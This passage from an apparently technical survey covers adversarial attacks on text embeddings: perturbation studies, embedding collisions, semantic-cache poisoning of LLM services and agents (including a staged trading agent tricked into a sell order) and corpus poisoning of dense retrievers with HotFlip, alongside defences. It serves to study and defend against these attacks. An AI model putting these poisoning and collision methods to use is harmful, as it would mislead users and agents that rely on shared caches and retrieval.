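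One would expect this result if embeddings encode exact numbers only weakly, but it doesn't show that noise damages numbers more than other content, because a single wrong number usually spoils a chain of arithmetic. The system withstood noise better when it decoded each prediction into text and encoded the text again. If a slightly disturbed vector still decodes to the right sentence, encoding that sentence again removes the disturbance. Passing the vector on directly carries the disturbance into the next step.

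### Random and chosen changes to the text

Someone who can edit a text but not its embedding cannot choose any vector they like, because each possible edit moves the embedding to one particular point, and most points near the original correspond to no edit. Choosing which word to change also gives a much smaller advantage over chance than choosing the direction in which to perturb a vector. If a sentence of 20 words contains one "not", deleting a word at random removes the "not" one time in 20, while choosing the word removes it every time.

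The most direct comparison of chosen and random edits used language models that predict text rather than encoders. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens in 300 Wikipedia passages and measured how badly six small models then predicted the text. They used negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that occur.

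The chosen replacements came from a version of HotFlip, a method that uses the gradient of the loss. If a token's input vector is $x$, a candidate's is $x'$ and the gradient is $g$, then to a first approximation the replacement changes the loss by

$$g \cdot (x' - x)$$

The best candidates differ from the original token in the direction of the gradient, just as a targeted perturbation points along the direction of a fact. Chan and colleagues used this estimate to find 50 promising tokens for each randomly chosen position, measured the actual loss for each token, and kept the one that increased the loss most, if any did. For the control, they put random tokens in the same positions, so the two versions differ only in the replacement tokens.

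| Model | 5%, chosen | 5%, random | 30%, chosen | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The columns give the largest share of tokens the method could replace. Chosen tokens did more damage in all six models at both rates, and GPT-2's internal states also moved farther from their original pattern. At 30%, GPT-2 did slightly worse than the score of about 10.8 it would have gotten by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

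The advantage is still much smaller than the factor of 32 in the derivation. GPT-2's loss on the unaltered text was 3.92, so at 30% the chosen tokens raised it by 7.1 and the random ones by 4.6, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio is probably this small mainly because almost any wrong token makes a text harder to predict, so random edits also raise the loss. Far fewer edits would reverse one fact while leaving the others alone, so a test of that might show a wider gap.

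The gradient is also a rough guide to the effect of replacing a whole token, because a linear estimate loses accuracy over so large a change. When Chan and colleagues tried only the top candidate at each position, GPT-2's loss at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. Most of the advantage came from measuring many candidates and keeping the one that raised the loss most. With one candidate, the method may also have accepted fewer replacements, which would lower the loss.

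Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, randomly corrupted the sentence pairs in STS-B and measured how well the cosines of nine encoders still agreed with human ratings. The agreement fell roughly as $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of words or characters affected. For missing words, $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine encoders. For random characters, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70.

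By that formula, dropping 10% of the words leaves about 86% of the original agreement, while replacing 10% of the characters leaves between 42% and 57%. Tao and colleagues trace most of the difference to tokenization. Dropping a word leaves the other tokens unchanged, but one wrong character can split a word into several unrelated fragments. At the same rate, character noise changed the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping words did.

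Contrastive training also made the encoders respond more alike to missing words. Eight models with $k$ between 2.1 and 9.7 all ended up between 1.41 and 1.57 after the same short course of training. But the curves are averages over at least 1,000 inputs, so they don't rule out failures on deliberately chosen edits. An encoder could keep 86% of its agreement with human ratings and still produce nearly the same embedding when a "not" is removed.

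Random changes to a text may also push a model consistently in one direction, contrary to the isotropic assumption. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, examined harmless variations of prompts, such as typos and different formatting. If $M(x)$ is one of the model's internal features or outputs for a prompt $x$, and $\delta$ is a random change, the average shift is

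$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[M(x + \delta)] - M(x)$$

If varying the prompt only added noise centred on the original value, the average change in each feature would be zero. For a large proportion of features it wasn't, so averaging over many variations would not recover the original value. In one classification task, subtracting a constant from an output recovered some of the accuracy lost to the variations, which would not work if the shifts had no preferred direction.

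The result comes from language models, so it doesn't show how far typos shift an encoder's embeddings. But it does mean that $r/\sqrt{d}$ may be too low for noise in the text. If typos tend to push embeddings the same way, the shift along some directions will be much larger than $r/\sqrt{d}$, even without targeting.

A better test of whether an encoder responds to meaning compares a meaningful edit with a meaningless one in the same place. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) does this by inserting either a negation or a neutral alteration into a sentence. An encoder from the GroNLP group usually placed the negated sentence farther from the original than the neutral one, as it should. With FastText, an older method based on vectors for words and word fragments, the negated sentence stayed closer to the original. The difference became harder to detect as sentences grew longer, which fits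 the earlier finding that surrounding text dilutes a change.

Such controls are necessary because rewording moves a model's representations too. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that edits that changed the meaning disturbed a language model's late layers more than superficial control edits did, but rewordings that kept the meaning sometimes caused even larger shifts.

### How far one model can move while another stays still

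An attacker who wants a paraphrase to fool one model often uses a second model to check that the meaning has stayed the same. The attacker then tries to move the first model's representation as far as possible while keeping the cosine similarity in the second model's space above a set limit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, work out the largest possible movement for small changes.

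They treat the possible rewordings near a text as a continuous space with $q$ directions and write a small rewording as a vector $s$. Near the original text, each model's response is approximately linear. The model under attack moves by $J_M s$ and the checking model by $J_P s$, where the matrices $J_M$ and $J_P$ contain the models' rates of change. With $A = J_M^\top J_M$ and $B = J_P^\top J_P$, the squared distances are $s^\top A s$ and $s^\top B s$, and the attacker's problem is

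$$\max_s \; s^\top A s \quad \text{subject to} \quad s^\top B s \leq \eta^2$$

Because the checking model's embeddings have length 1, a distance of $\eta$ corresponds to a cosine of $1 - \eta^2/2$. The solution is the rewording with the largest ratio of $s^\top A s$ to $s^\top B s$, made as large as the budget allows. That ratio is the top generalised eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, so the attacked model's embedding can move at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$.

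Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are only two independent kinds of rewording. One unit of the first moves the embeddings in both models by 1. One unit of the second moves the checking model's embedding by 0.1 and the attacked model's by 0.5. The ratios of the attacked model's squared distance to the checking model's are 1 and 25, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is 25. With a minimum cosine of 0.99, $\eta$ is 0.141, and the attacked model's embedding can move by up to five times that, or 0.71.

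To change a classifier's answer, a rewording must move the text's representation far enough towards the decision boundary. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define a second quantity, $\Sigma$, so that $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma}$ is the farthest the representation can move in that direction. The answer can change if this exceeds the distance to the boundary. A random rewording with the same budget would typically move only $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma/q}$ towards the boundary, where $q$ is the number of available rewordings, if every direction is equally likely when distances are measured with the checking model. A targeted rewording can therefore move $\sqrt{q}$ times as far towards the boundary as a typical random one. The same result holds for noise in a vector, with the number of coordinates in place of $q$. The researchers choose $q$, so it doesn't count all the ways someone could reword a sentence.

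They tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial sentences, with MiniLM as the checking model. One version of the test used real paraphrases of 185 sentences, with a median of 35 paraphrases per sentence. At the largest budgets, the linear theory predicted that about 97% of the sentences could be made to change class, but the real paraphrases changed the class of about 39%.

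The gap arises partly because 35 paraphrases cover very few of the possible directions, so a failed search is weak evidence that a sentence is safe. The theory also overstates the effect of larger changes. In a version where the words could vary continuously, the linear prediction was accurate only up to an $\eta$ of about 0.03, equivalent to a cosine above 0.999. The real paraphrases were all further from the original, with cosines below about 0.97, so a threshold of 0.99 would have left no candidates to search.

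The theory is better at identifying which sentences are most vulnerable. For each sentence, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated the smallest budget at which the theory predicts a change of class. In 91% of comparisons, a sentence whose class changed within the median budget had a lower predicted budget than one whose class didn't. The predicted budgets had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the smallest distances at which a paraphrase actually changed the class. They were always too small, so they are useful for ranking sentences but not as safety margins.

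$\lambda_{\max}$ may be large because the attacked model overreacts to a harmless rewording, or because the checking model barely registers a real change of meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to $B$ to keep the ratio from growing without limit when a rewording moves the attacked model but not the checking model. MiniLM's reliability as the checking model is doubtful, since it failed every trial on duration, motion and location in Lin's test. Some of the "paraphrases" that changed FinBERT's answer may have changed the meaning enough to justify a different answer.

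*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examines attacks that replace words one at a time and use a sentence encoder to reject bad replacements. No cosine threshold separated valid replacements from invalid ones well. Comparing whole sentences instead of a 15-word window around the replaced word raised the scores but did not fix the poor separation.

Some of those attacks also compare each new version only with the one before it, so the text can drift away from the original. A cosine of 0.99 allows a turn of about 8 degrees. After ten such turns in random directions, the cosine with the original would still be about 0.90, but if all ten were in the same direction, they would total 81 degrees and the cosine would fall to 0.16.

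## Different texts with nearly the same embedding

A near-copy with an altered fact scores high because the two texts share their topic and nearly all their words. In an embedding collision, two texts get nearly the same embedding even though they share neither wording nor topic. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) was the first paper to describe such pairs. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, the paper's search method produced a string that begins "Pay off your mortgage" and ends in disconnected words. A model trained to recognise paraphrases classified the two as a match with at least 99% confidence.

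### Why collisions exist and why chance rarely finds them

Collisions have to exist because there are far more texts than clearly distinguishable vectors. Take $N$ vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, each at least a distance $\delta$ from all the others. Balls of radius $\delta/2$ around them do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \delta/2$. Comparing volumes gives

$$N \leq \left(1 + \frac{2}{\delta}\right)^d$$

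A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a $\delta$ of 0.141. With 384 dimensions, the size of MiniLM's embeddings, $N$ is at most about $10^{453}$. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{895}$ texts of 200 tokens. If we pick texts one by one, each at least $\delta$ from all those already picked, we can pick at most $N$. Once no more can be picked, every text is within $\delta$ of a picked one, so at least one picked text has some $10^{442}$ others at a cosine of 0.99 or more. Only about $10^{415}$ texts differ from it in 80 or fewer of the 200 positions, so nearly all of those neighbours differ from it in more than 80.

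This rules out an encoder that gives high scores only to texts with similar wording. It doesn't prove that two readable texts on different topics can have nearly the same embedding, because almost all strings of 200 tokens are gibberish.

Unrelated texts rarely collide by chance. The cosine of two random directions in 384 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a score of 0.85 is almost 17 standard deviations above the mean. Real embeddings are closer together than random directions, but *LaCache* (Liang, Wang et al., 2026) found no collisions among 500 random pairs of search queries. Its cutoffs imply that with BGE-large, 99% of the random pairs scored below about 0.56 and 99% of paraphrases scored at least 0.84. With MiniLM, the corresponding scores were about 0.23 and 0.71. A sample of 500 can only rule out chance rates above roughly 0.6%. A much lower rate could still matter,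 because a cache compares each new query with every stored one.

A deliberate search does far better at finding such texts. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing embeddings with hashes. Both encoders and hash functions map texts of any length to outputs of fixed length, so both must have collisions. But in a cryptographic hash, the smallest change to the input scrambles the whole output, so a near miss is no help in choosing what to try next. Encoders are designed so that a small change to the text usually moves the embedding only a little. A program can therefore approach a target embedding by changing a few words at a time and keeping the changes that raise the cosine similarity.

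Zhang and colleagues conclude that a cache cannot have both a high hit rate and resistance to collisions, but their formal result is weaker. If a cache answers a share $h$ of queries, and the stored answer would be correct for a share $v$, then at least $1 - v/h$ of the hits are wrong. With $h$ at 40% and $v$ at 30%, at least a quarter of the hits are wrong. The bound does not constrain a cache that answers fewer queries than it could answer correctly, so the argument that the conflict is unavoidable depends on the hash comparison.

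### The first collisions

Song and colleagues call a collision the inverse of an adversarial example. In an adversarial example, a tiny change to the input produces a very different output, whereas in a collision, very different inputs produce similar outputs. For an input $x$ and a model's similarity score $S$, they look for

$$\max_c \; S(x, c) \quad \text{subject to } c \text{ being unrelated to } x$$

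There are too many possible texts to try them all, so the search temporarily replaces each word with a weighted mixture of words. The similarity score then has a gradient with respect to the weights, which the program can follow before converting the mixtures back into real words. A second version also rewards text to which a language model assigns high probability, which makes the result more fluent. Both versions require full access to the parameters of the model that computes the score.

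| Task | How the model reads the texts | Success | Unconstrained search | Fluent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases (MRPC) | together | score above 0.5 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Detecting duplicate questions (Quora) | together | score above 0.5 | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Searching news articles | together | irrelevant article enters the top 10 | 49.9% | 12.3% |
| Choosing a reply in a chat | separately | first place | 99.8% | 86.0% |
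| Choosing a summary sentence | together | first place | 99.4% | 30.4% |

Only the chat row involves two separately computed embeddings. (A second chat model gave almost the same results.) Even there, the model compares them by dot product rather than cosine, so a collision with a long vector can outscore the correct reply even if the vector doesn't point in quite the right direction. The unconstrained collisions scored 23.8 on average and the correct replies 17.1, which suggests that length may have helped. The experiments show that unrelated text can get high scores from many kinds of similarity model, but they don't measure how easily it can get a high cosine similarity.

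The texts may also be more closely related than the definition allows. Song and colleagues barred the search from using the input's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words most similar to the input. They then compared the results with the inputs using BERTScore, a similarity measure based on token states. The average scores were negative for every task, while those for genuine matches were positive. But the string about the mortgage still contains the word "marijuana", so the filter missed at least one strong cue.

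Collisions found on one model worked on another only if the two were closely related. For a BERT paraphrase model, 64.5% of the unconstrained collisions also worked on a copy trained from a different random seed, but none worked on RoBERTa.

Later searches that used cosine as the score have succeeded against current encoders. Zhang and colleagues added text to unrelated prompts to raise their cosine similarity with a chosen question to at least 0.80. With access to the target encoder, the search succeeded in 92 to 94% of cases for MiniLM and small versions of GTE, E5 and BGE. Liang and colleagues repeated the attack with BGE-large and MiniLM and got hit rates of 80% and 79%.

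### When a colliding query returns the same result

Let $Q$ be the embedding of a real query and $Q^*$ that of a colliding one. Suppose that passage $c_1$ scores higher than passage $c_2$ for the real query, and that all four vectors have length 1. For the colliding query, the gap between the two scores is

$$Q^* \cdot (c_1 - c_2) = Q \cdot (c_1 - c_2) - (Q - Q^*) \cdot (c_1 - c_2)$$

A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so the last term can remove at most $\lVert Q - Q^* \rVert \, \lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert$ from the original gap. The passages can change places only if

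$$Q \cdot (c_1 - c_2) \leq \lVert Q - Q^* \rVert \, \lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert, \qquad \lVert Q - Q^* \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(Q, Q^*)}$$

The distance between the queries is 0.141 at a cosine of 0.99 and 0.548 at 0.85. As a made-up example, let the top passage score 0.80 for the real query. A rival certainly stays behind it if the rival's own score for the real query is below the value shown:

| Rival passage | Distance from the top passage | Queries at cosine 0.99 | Queries at cosine 0.85 |
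|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the top passage (cosine 0.8) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated to the top passage (cosine 0) | 1.41 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

At 0.99 the bound is useful because only a rival that already scores fairly close to the top passage could overtake it. At 0.85 it guarantees very little, because even an unrelated passage that scores 0.10 for the real query could in principle rank first for the colliding one. Replacing $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$ with $\sqrt{1 - \cos^2}$ gives a slightly sharper bound, but this only changes the last entry from 0.03 to 0.06.

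The bound describes the worst case, in which the difference between the queries raises the rival's score as much as possible relative to the other passage's. A difference in a random direction barely affects any particular comparison, for the same reason that random noise doesn't. With 384 dimensions and a cosine of 0.85, a gap of 0.10 between two similar passages would typically shrink to about 0.085, give or take 0.02, and their order would stay the same. This may be why Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026), in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, found that meaningless strings can often retrieve what a real query retrieves, while random strings rarely do. A gap of 0.01 would be much more likely to reverse, and the best passages in a large collection may well be that close.

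### Collisions in semantic caches

A semantic cache is easier to attack than a search engine, because a colliding query only has to reach the cache's similarity threshold and score higher than the other stored queries. It does not have to preserve a ranking of passages.

The attacker that Zhang and colleagues consider is an ordinary user of a service whose customers share one cache. This attacker can send prompts and observe the answers and how long they take, but cannot edit the cache, and does not know the encoder's parameters, its vectors or the threshold. The search therefore runs on a surrogate, a public encoder that stands in for the unknown one. For an attacker's prompt $p$, a target question $v$ and a surrogate $g$, it looks for an added text $s$ that minimises

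$$1 - \cos\big(g(p \oplus s), \, g(v)\big) + \lambda \, \text{PPL}(p \oplus s)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts and PPL is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. The second term keeps the text from looking too odd, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The language model answers the combined prompt, and the cache stores the answer under its embedding. If another user then asks $v$, the cache may return that answer without running the model.

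Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 target questions, using BGE-small as the surrogate and a cache based on E5-small with a threshold of 0.80. They also attacked cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft. The table gives the share of target questions that received the planted entry:

| Cache | No attack | Candidates checked on the target itself | Candidates screened with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
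| GPTCache, an open-source cache | 0% | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| AWS Bedrock | 0% | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure API Management | 0% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

In GPTCache, the returned answer also contained the attacker's content for 81.1% and 77.1% of the questions. These rates are slightly lower than the hit rates because the language model had refused some of the malicious prompts.

Collisions transferred between encoders much better than they did for Song and colleagues. The hit rates for each pair of surrogate and target were:

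| Target | Surrogate MiniLM | Surrogate GTE | Surrogate E5 | Surrogate BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| GTE | 78.6% | 92.1% | 60.4% | 56.1% |
| E5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 52.6% | 81.7% | 93.1% |

The encoders fall into two pairs, MiniLM with GTE and E5 with BGE. The rates drop to 50–60% when the surrogate and target come from different pairs. The main GPTCache test used a surrogate and target from the same pair, so an attacker who chooses a surrogate from the wrong pair would probably do worse than the 83.1% reported there.

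A threshold of 0.80 is also rather low for an E5 encoder. Random sentences averaged about 0.70 with E5-large in Parupudi's measurements, so a search has to raise the similarity by only about 0.10. But the attack doesn't require a high baseline, since it also reached 93.4% on MiniLM, where random pairs score far lower.

A more serious doubt is that the test sent the exact question the search had targeted, while real users will phrase it differently. If a collision has a cosine of 0.85 with the target question, a paraphrase has 0.84, and their deviations from it are at right angles, the collision and the paraphrase have a cosine of $0.85 \times 0.84$, or 0.71, which would miss the threshold. However, *Similarity Is Not Validity* assumes an attacker who doesn't know the exact future query, and the attack still succeeded in 91.6% of cases on an undefended cache with E5, so rewording alone evidently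 gives little protection with that encoder.

The consequences are worse for an agent, a system in which the language model's output triggers actions. In an agent with a shared cache, the attack reached a hit rate of 90.6%, and the share of tasks for which the agent chose the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%. This is almost exactly the result expected if every hit returned the wrong tool and misses were handled as normal. Correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a single staged demonstration with a trading agent, a user asked about market news and the cache returned an order to sell 5,000 shares, which the agent executed on that user's account. An agent that asked for confirmation before trading would have avoided the loss.

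An attacker can poison a cache without a true collision. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, used queries that stay close to the target question but lead the language model to give a chosen answer. The queries' average cosine similarity with the target was 0.87 when the attacker didn't know the encoder, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache and 82 to 89% on three cloud services. Afiffy, Fakhr and Maghraby (2026), in *Enhancing adversarial resilience in semantic caching for secure retrieval augmented generation systems*, also warn that small changes of wording can cause wrong hits in caches that rely on similarity alone.

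Caches also have features that limit both attacks. According to Wu and colleagues, by default GPTCache holds only 1,000 entries and discards old ones as new ones arrive, and Alibaba's service deletes entries after 10 seconds. The attacker therefore has to keep planting the entry. GPTCache also checks the best candidates with a second model by default, so a collision would have to work on both models. The three cloud services use the same model to find candidates and to check them, which removes that protection.

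### Defences and the hits they cost

The simplest reliable defence is to give each user a separate cache, so that planted entries never reach anyone else. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much this reduces cache hits, but the loss is probably large. Wu and colleagues point out that one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly, so most of the savings come from sharing answers between users.

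Other defences keep the cache shared and try to reject bad hits. *Similarity Is Not Validity* compares several of them on E5, each adjusted to reject about 5% of legitimate hits. Besides collisions, the test includes queries with a wrong answer appended and fluent rewrites that steer the model towards one. The share of poisoned entries that each defence blocked was:

| Defence | Collisions | Appended wrong answers | Fluent rewrites |
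|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cosine threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| Add a secret string to every text before encoding ("salting") | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% |
| Require three encoders to agree | 98.6% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Reject texts with high perplexity | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Compare the start of a fresh answer with the stored one | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| Delete parts of the stored query and compare again | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% |

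Surprisingly, a somewhat stricter threshold stops nearly all the collisions in the first row, so most of them must score above the usual cutoff but below genuine paraphrases. An attacker could respond by searching for longer, which this row doesn't test. The fluent entries are much harder to catch because they are closer to near-copies and their scores overlap with those of honest queries.

Salting lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points in the original study by Zhang and colleagues, but it blocked every collision in the later test. The difference is probably because the later test also adjusted the threshold, which blocked 95.5% of collisions even without salt.

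Liang and colleagues proposed comparing answers. When a query matches a cached one, a language model generates the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if it begins similarly. With BGE-large, this reduced successful collisions from 80% to zero, while the hit rate on legitimate paraphrases fell from 100% to 93%. With MiniLM, the hit rate on legitimate paraphrases fell from 95% to 85%. Generating the tokens took about 0.07 to 0.11 seconds per match in their tests. The check is weak against a wrong answer whose wording resembles the right one. An attack that asked for the correct answer first and added the harmful content afterwards still succeeded in 17% of attempts.

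The last defence in the table relies on poisoned queries having one part that makes the embedding match and another that produces the bad answer. Deleting the second part should therefore raise the cosine with the incoming query, while deleting part of a genuine paraphrase usually lowers it. A second check tests whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer, so that harmless phrases such as "please answer briefly" don't cause a rejection. The cache computes the embeddings of the shortened queries in advance, and each hit takes only about 0.02 to 0.12 milliseconds longer.

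On real prompts, this defence rejected between 3.5% and 30.6% of all hits, depending on the collection. The highest figure comes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. At a threshold of 0.90, 84.2% of the LMArena hits were wrong even without an attack, because the two prompts needed different answers. Nearly all the hits the defence rejected there were wrong, so it lost few useful ones. But it still let most wrong hits through, and by these figures about 78% of the remaining hits were wrong.

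## Planted passages that rank high for many queries

Corpus poisoning means adding texts to a collection so that a retriever returns them for queries they do not answer. One added text can affect many questions at once, whereas a colliding entry in a semantic cache mostly harms people who ask one particular question. The attacker does not change the encoder or the existing texts, and only needs somewhere to add text, such as a wiki, a forum or a web page that the operator's crawler will visit.

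Researchers usually measure an attack's success as the share of test queries for which at least one planted passage appears in the top $k$ results. This measure is lenient because, with $k = 20$, a query counts as a success even if the planted passage ranks 20th and the other 19 results are genuine.

Let $s(q, a)$ be the score of a planted passage $a$ for a query $q$, and let $s_k(q)$ be the score of the $k$-th best genuine passage. A planted passage reaches the top $k$ exactly when the best-scoring one satisfies

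$$s(q, a) > s_k(q)$$

The cosine similarity a planted passage needs to be retrieved can be fairly low. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) searched 100,000 documents with the encoder BGE-large and reported a typical cosine of about 0.68 for the tenth-best result. A passage that repeats the query would normally score close to 1, so an attacker can easily get one into the results for a single known query. Writing a passage that scores high enough for thousands of queries the attacker has never seen is much harder.

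### One passage for many queries

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, were the first to test this harder version. They took a set of $n$ training queries and searched for the passage with the highest average score:

$$\max_a \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E_q(q_i) \cdot E_p(a) \; = \; \max_a \; \bar{q} \cdot E_p(a)$$

Here $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the encoders for queries and passages, and $\bar{q}$ is the mean of the query embeddings. The two sides are equal because averaging a passage's dot products with the query embeddings gives its dot product with their mean. The search therefore has a single target, $\bar{q}$, however many queries there are. To cover different subjects, Zhong and colleagues grouped similar queries and produced one passage per group.

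The search uses HotFlip, the gradient method described earlier, to replace tokens one at a time. The gradient gives only a rough, first-order estimate of each replacement's score, so the program has to measure the real scores of the most promising ones. In Su, Nakov and Cardie's *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the token that the estimate ranked first was the best choice only 9% of the time, and the best choice was among the top ten 58% of the time.

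The resulting passages are gibberish with a few topical words. One that targets basketball questions contains "rookie" and "bulls" among dozens of unrelated words.

Zhong and colleagues tested the passages on Natural Questions, a set of real questions with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages to search. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025. The table gives the share of unseen questions with a planted passage in the top 20:

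| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, repeated | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

Contriever learned from unlabelled text, while the other four, including DPR (the Wikipedia system of Karpukhin and colleagues), were trained further on questions paired with the passages that answer them. These four supervised retrievers are harder to attack, but with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the original attack still succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever.

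The repeat confirmed most of the results, but Contriever-ms proved far more vulnerable to a single passage than the original paper reported. Li and colleagues suspect a typo, but a single typo can't fully explain the difference, because the original figures for this retriever are also lower in other tests. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, the success rate was 34.9% in the original paper and 95.3% in the repeat.

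Li and colleagues also used the shortcut in the formula above. They targeted the average embedding of a batch of queries instead of each query separately, which cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes with similar success rates.

The size of the collection also matters, because a planted passage must compete with more genuine ones in a larger collection. When Su and colleagues tested on random samples of 10,000 passages, a single HotFlip passage reached the top 20 for about 66% of the Natural Questions queries with ANCE, compared with 1% in the full collection. The twentieth-best passage in such a sample would rank only about 5,400th in the full collection. Other settings differed as well, but we can infer little about large search engines from success rates on small samples.

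### What carries over, and what doesn't

The planted passages also rank high for queries on subjects they were not written for. Zhong and colleagues added 50 passages, made for Contriever with Natural Questions, to other collections. The passages reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the queries about finance, 97.2% of those from the question site Quora and 76.1% of those about scientific papers.

Overlap between the training queries and the new ones explains only part of this. When Zhong and colleagues added only the passage that best matched the nearest training query, success on the scientific papers fell from 76.1% to 25.2%, so most of the successes must have come from passages aimed at other groups of queries.

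Planted passages hardly ever work on a different encoder. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between closely related models and no transfer between different families, and Li and colleagues got 0% for most pairs of encoders. An attacker therefore needs to know or correctly guess which encoder the system uses. BM25, which matches words, did not return any planted passages. This was true even when Zhong and colleagues optimised passages for BM25 itself, which produced texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times.

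Knowing the users' queries is less important. Li and colleagues replaced the training queries with passages from the collection and aimed the planted passages at the average of their embeddings. They planted passages amounting to 0.01% of each collection, about one in a collection of 8,674 arguments and six in a collection of 57,638 financial texts. With Contriever, these reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries. They had very little effect on DPR or the newer retriever Dragon+.

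### How much of the success is vector length

All the retrievers in that table compare vectors by dot product, so a passage with a long vector can score well for queries it has little in common with. In Li and colleagues' attack without queries, the vectors of planted passages for Contriever averaged 8.51 in length, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At about five times the usual length, a planted passage with a cosine of 0.15 scores the same as an ordinary passage with a cosine of about 0.76. For Dragon+, the planted vectors were only 8% longer than ordinary ones, which may be why it resisted the attack.

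Zhong and colleagues tested capping the length of every passage vector as a defense. With a cap of 1.75, the attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary queries with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. When they gave every passage vector the same length, which amounts to ranking by cosine, the attack's success rate fell to 0%.

The most widely cited result about corpus poisoning is largely about dot products, so it doesn't show that one gibberish passage can have a high cosine with most queries. The 0% result doesn't show that cosine is safe either, because the search optimised those passages for the dot product, which can be increased by a longer vector as well as by a better angle.

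Pathak and Sharma optimised each text for cosine similarity to one target query. Under BGE-large, their gibberish texts reached an average cosine of 0.77 with their targets, enough to enter the top ten for 92% of them. Ranking by cosine therefore removes the advantage of longer vectors, but planted texts can still rank high. There is less evidence on whether a few texts could rank high for most queries at once. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that success rates against newer encoders vary substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the number of planted documents.

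### A nonsense copy of a real document

Another way to do without the queries is to imitate a document that already ranks well. The planted text is then an embedding collision with that document and, as with colliding queries, scores nearly the same. Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, look for such texts by training a small network to alter the document's token states. The training objective has two parts that pull in opposite directions:

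$$L = \text{(squared change in the embedding)} - \min(\text{CE}, \lambda)$$

CE is a cross-entropy that grows as the original words become less likely. Lowering $L$ therefore keeps the embedding in place while changing the wording, and $\lambda$ limits how much credit the network can get for changing it. A second model turns the altered token states back into text. (This is easier than reconstructing a text from a single pooled vector.)

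Li and Lupart attacked SimLM, a retriever trained on MS MARCO, by imitating the top-ranked document for up to 100 queries per dataset. As controls, they decoded token states with random noise added and used HotFlip. The table gives the share of queries with the planted text in the top ten, and the perplexity of the texts:

| Dataset | Random noise | HotFlip | New attack | Perplexity, HotFlip | Perplexity, new attack |
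|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 (web search) | 2% | 68% | 43% | 6,033 | 189 |
| Natural Questions | 3% | 77% | 49% | 8,022 | 231 |
| FiQA (finance) | 5% | 58% | 37% | 6,072 | 159 |

The random noise almost always failed, which fits the earlier point that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. The new attack reaches the top ten less often than HotFlip, but the two reach the top 50 about equally often on two of these three datasets. The new attack is also faster than HotFlip and produces texts with lower perplexity. On the Quora data, the perplexity of these texts largely overlapped with that of real documents.

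The texts are still nonsense to a reader, but a program that checks only perplexity might not detect them. Three search specialists examined 30 of them and judged that 90% did not answer the query and 93% did not convey the same information as the original.

### Vectors near the centre of the space

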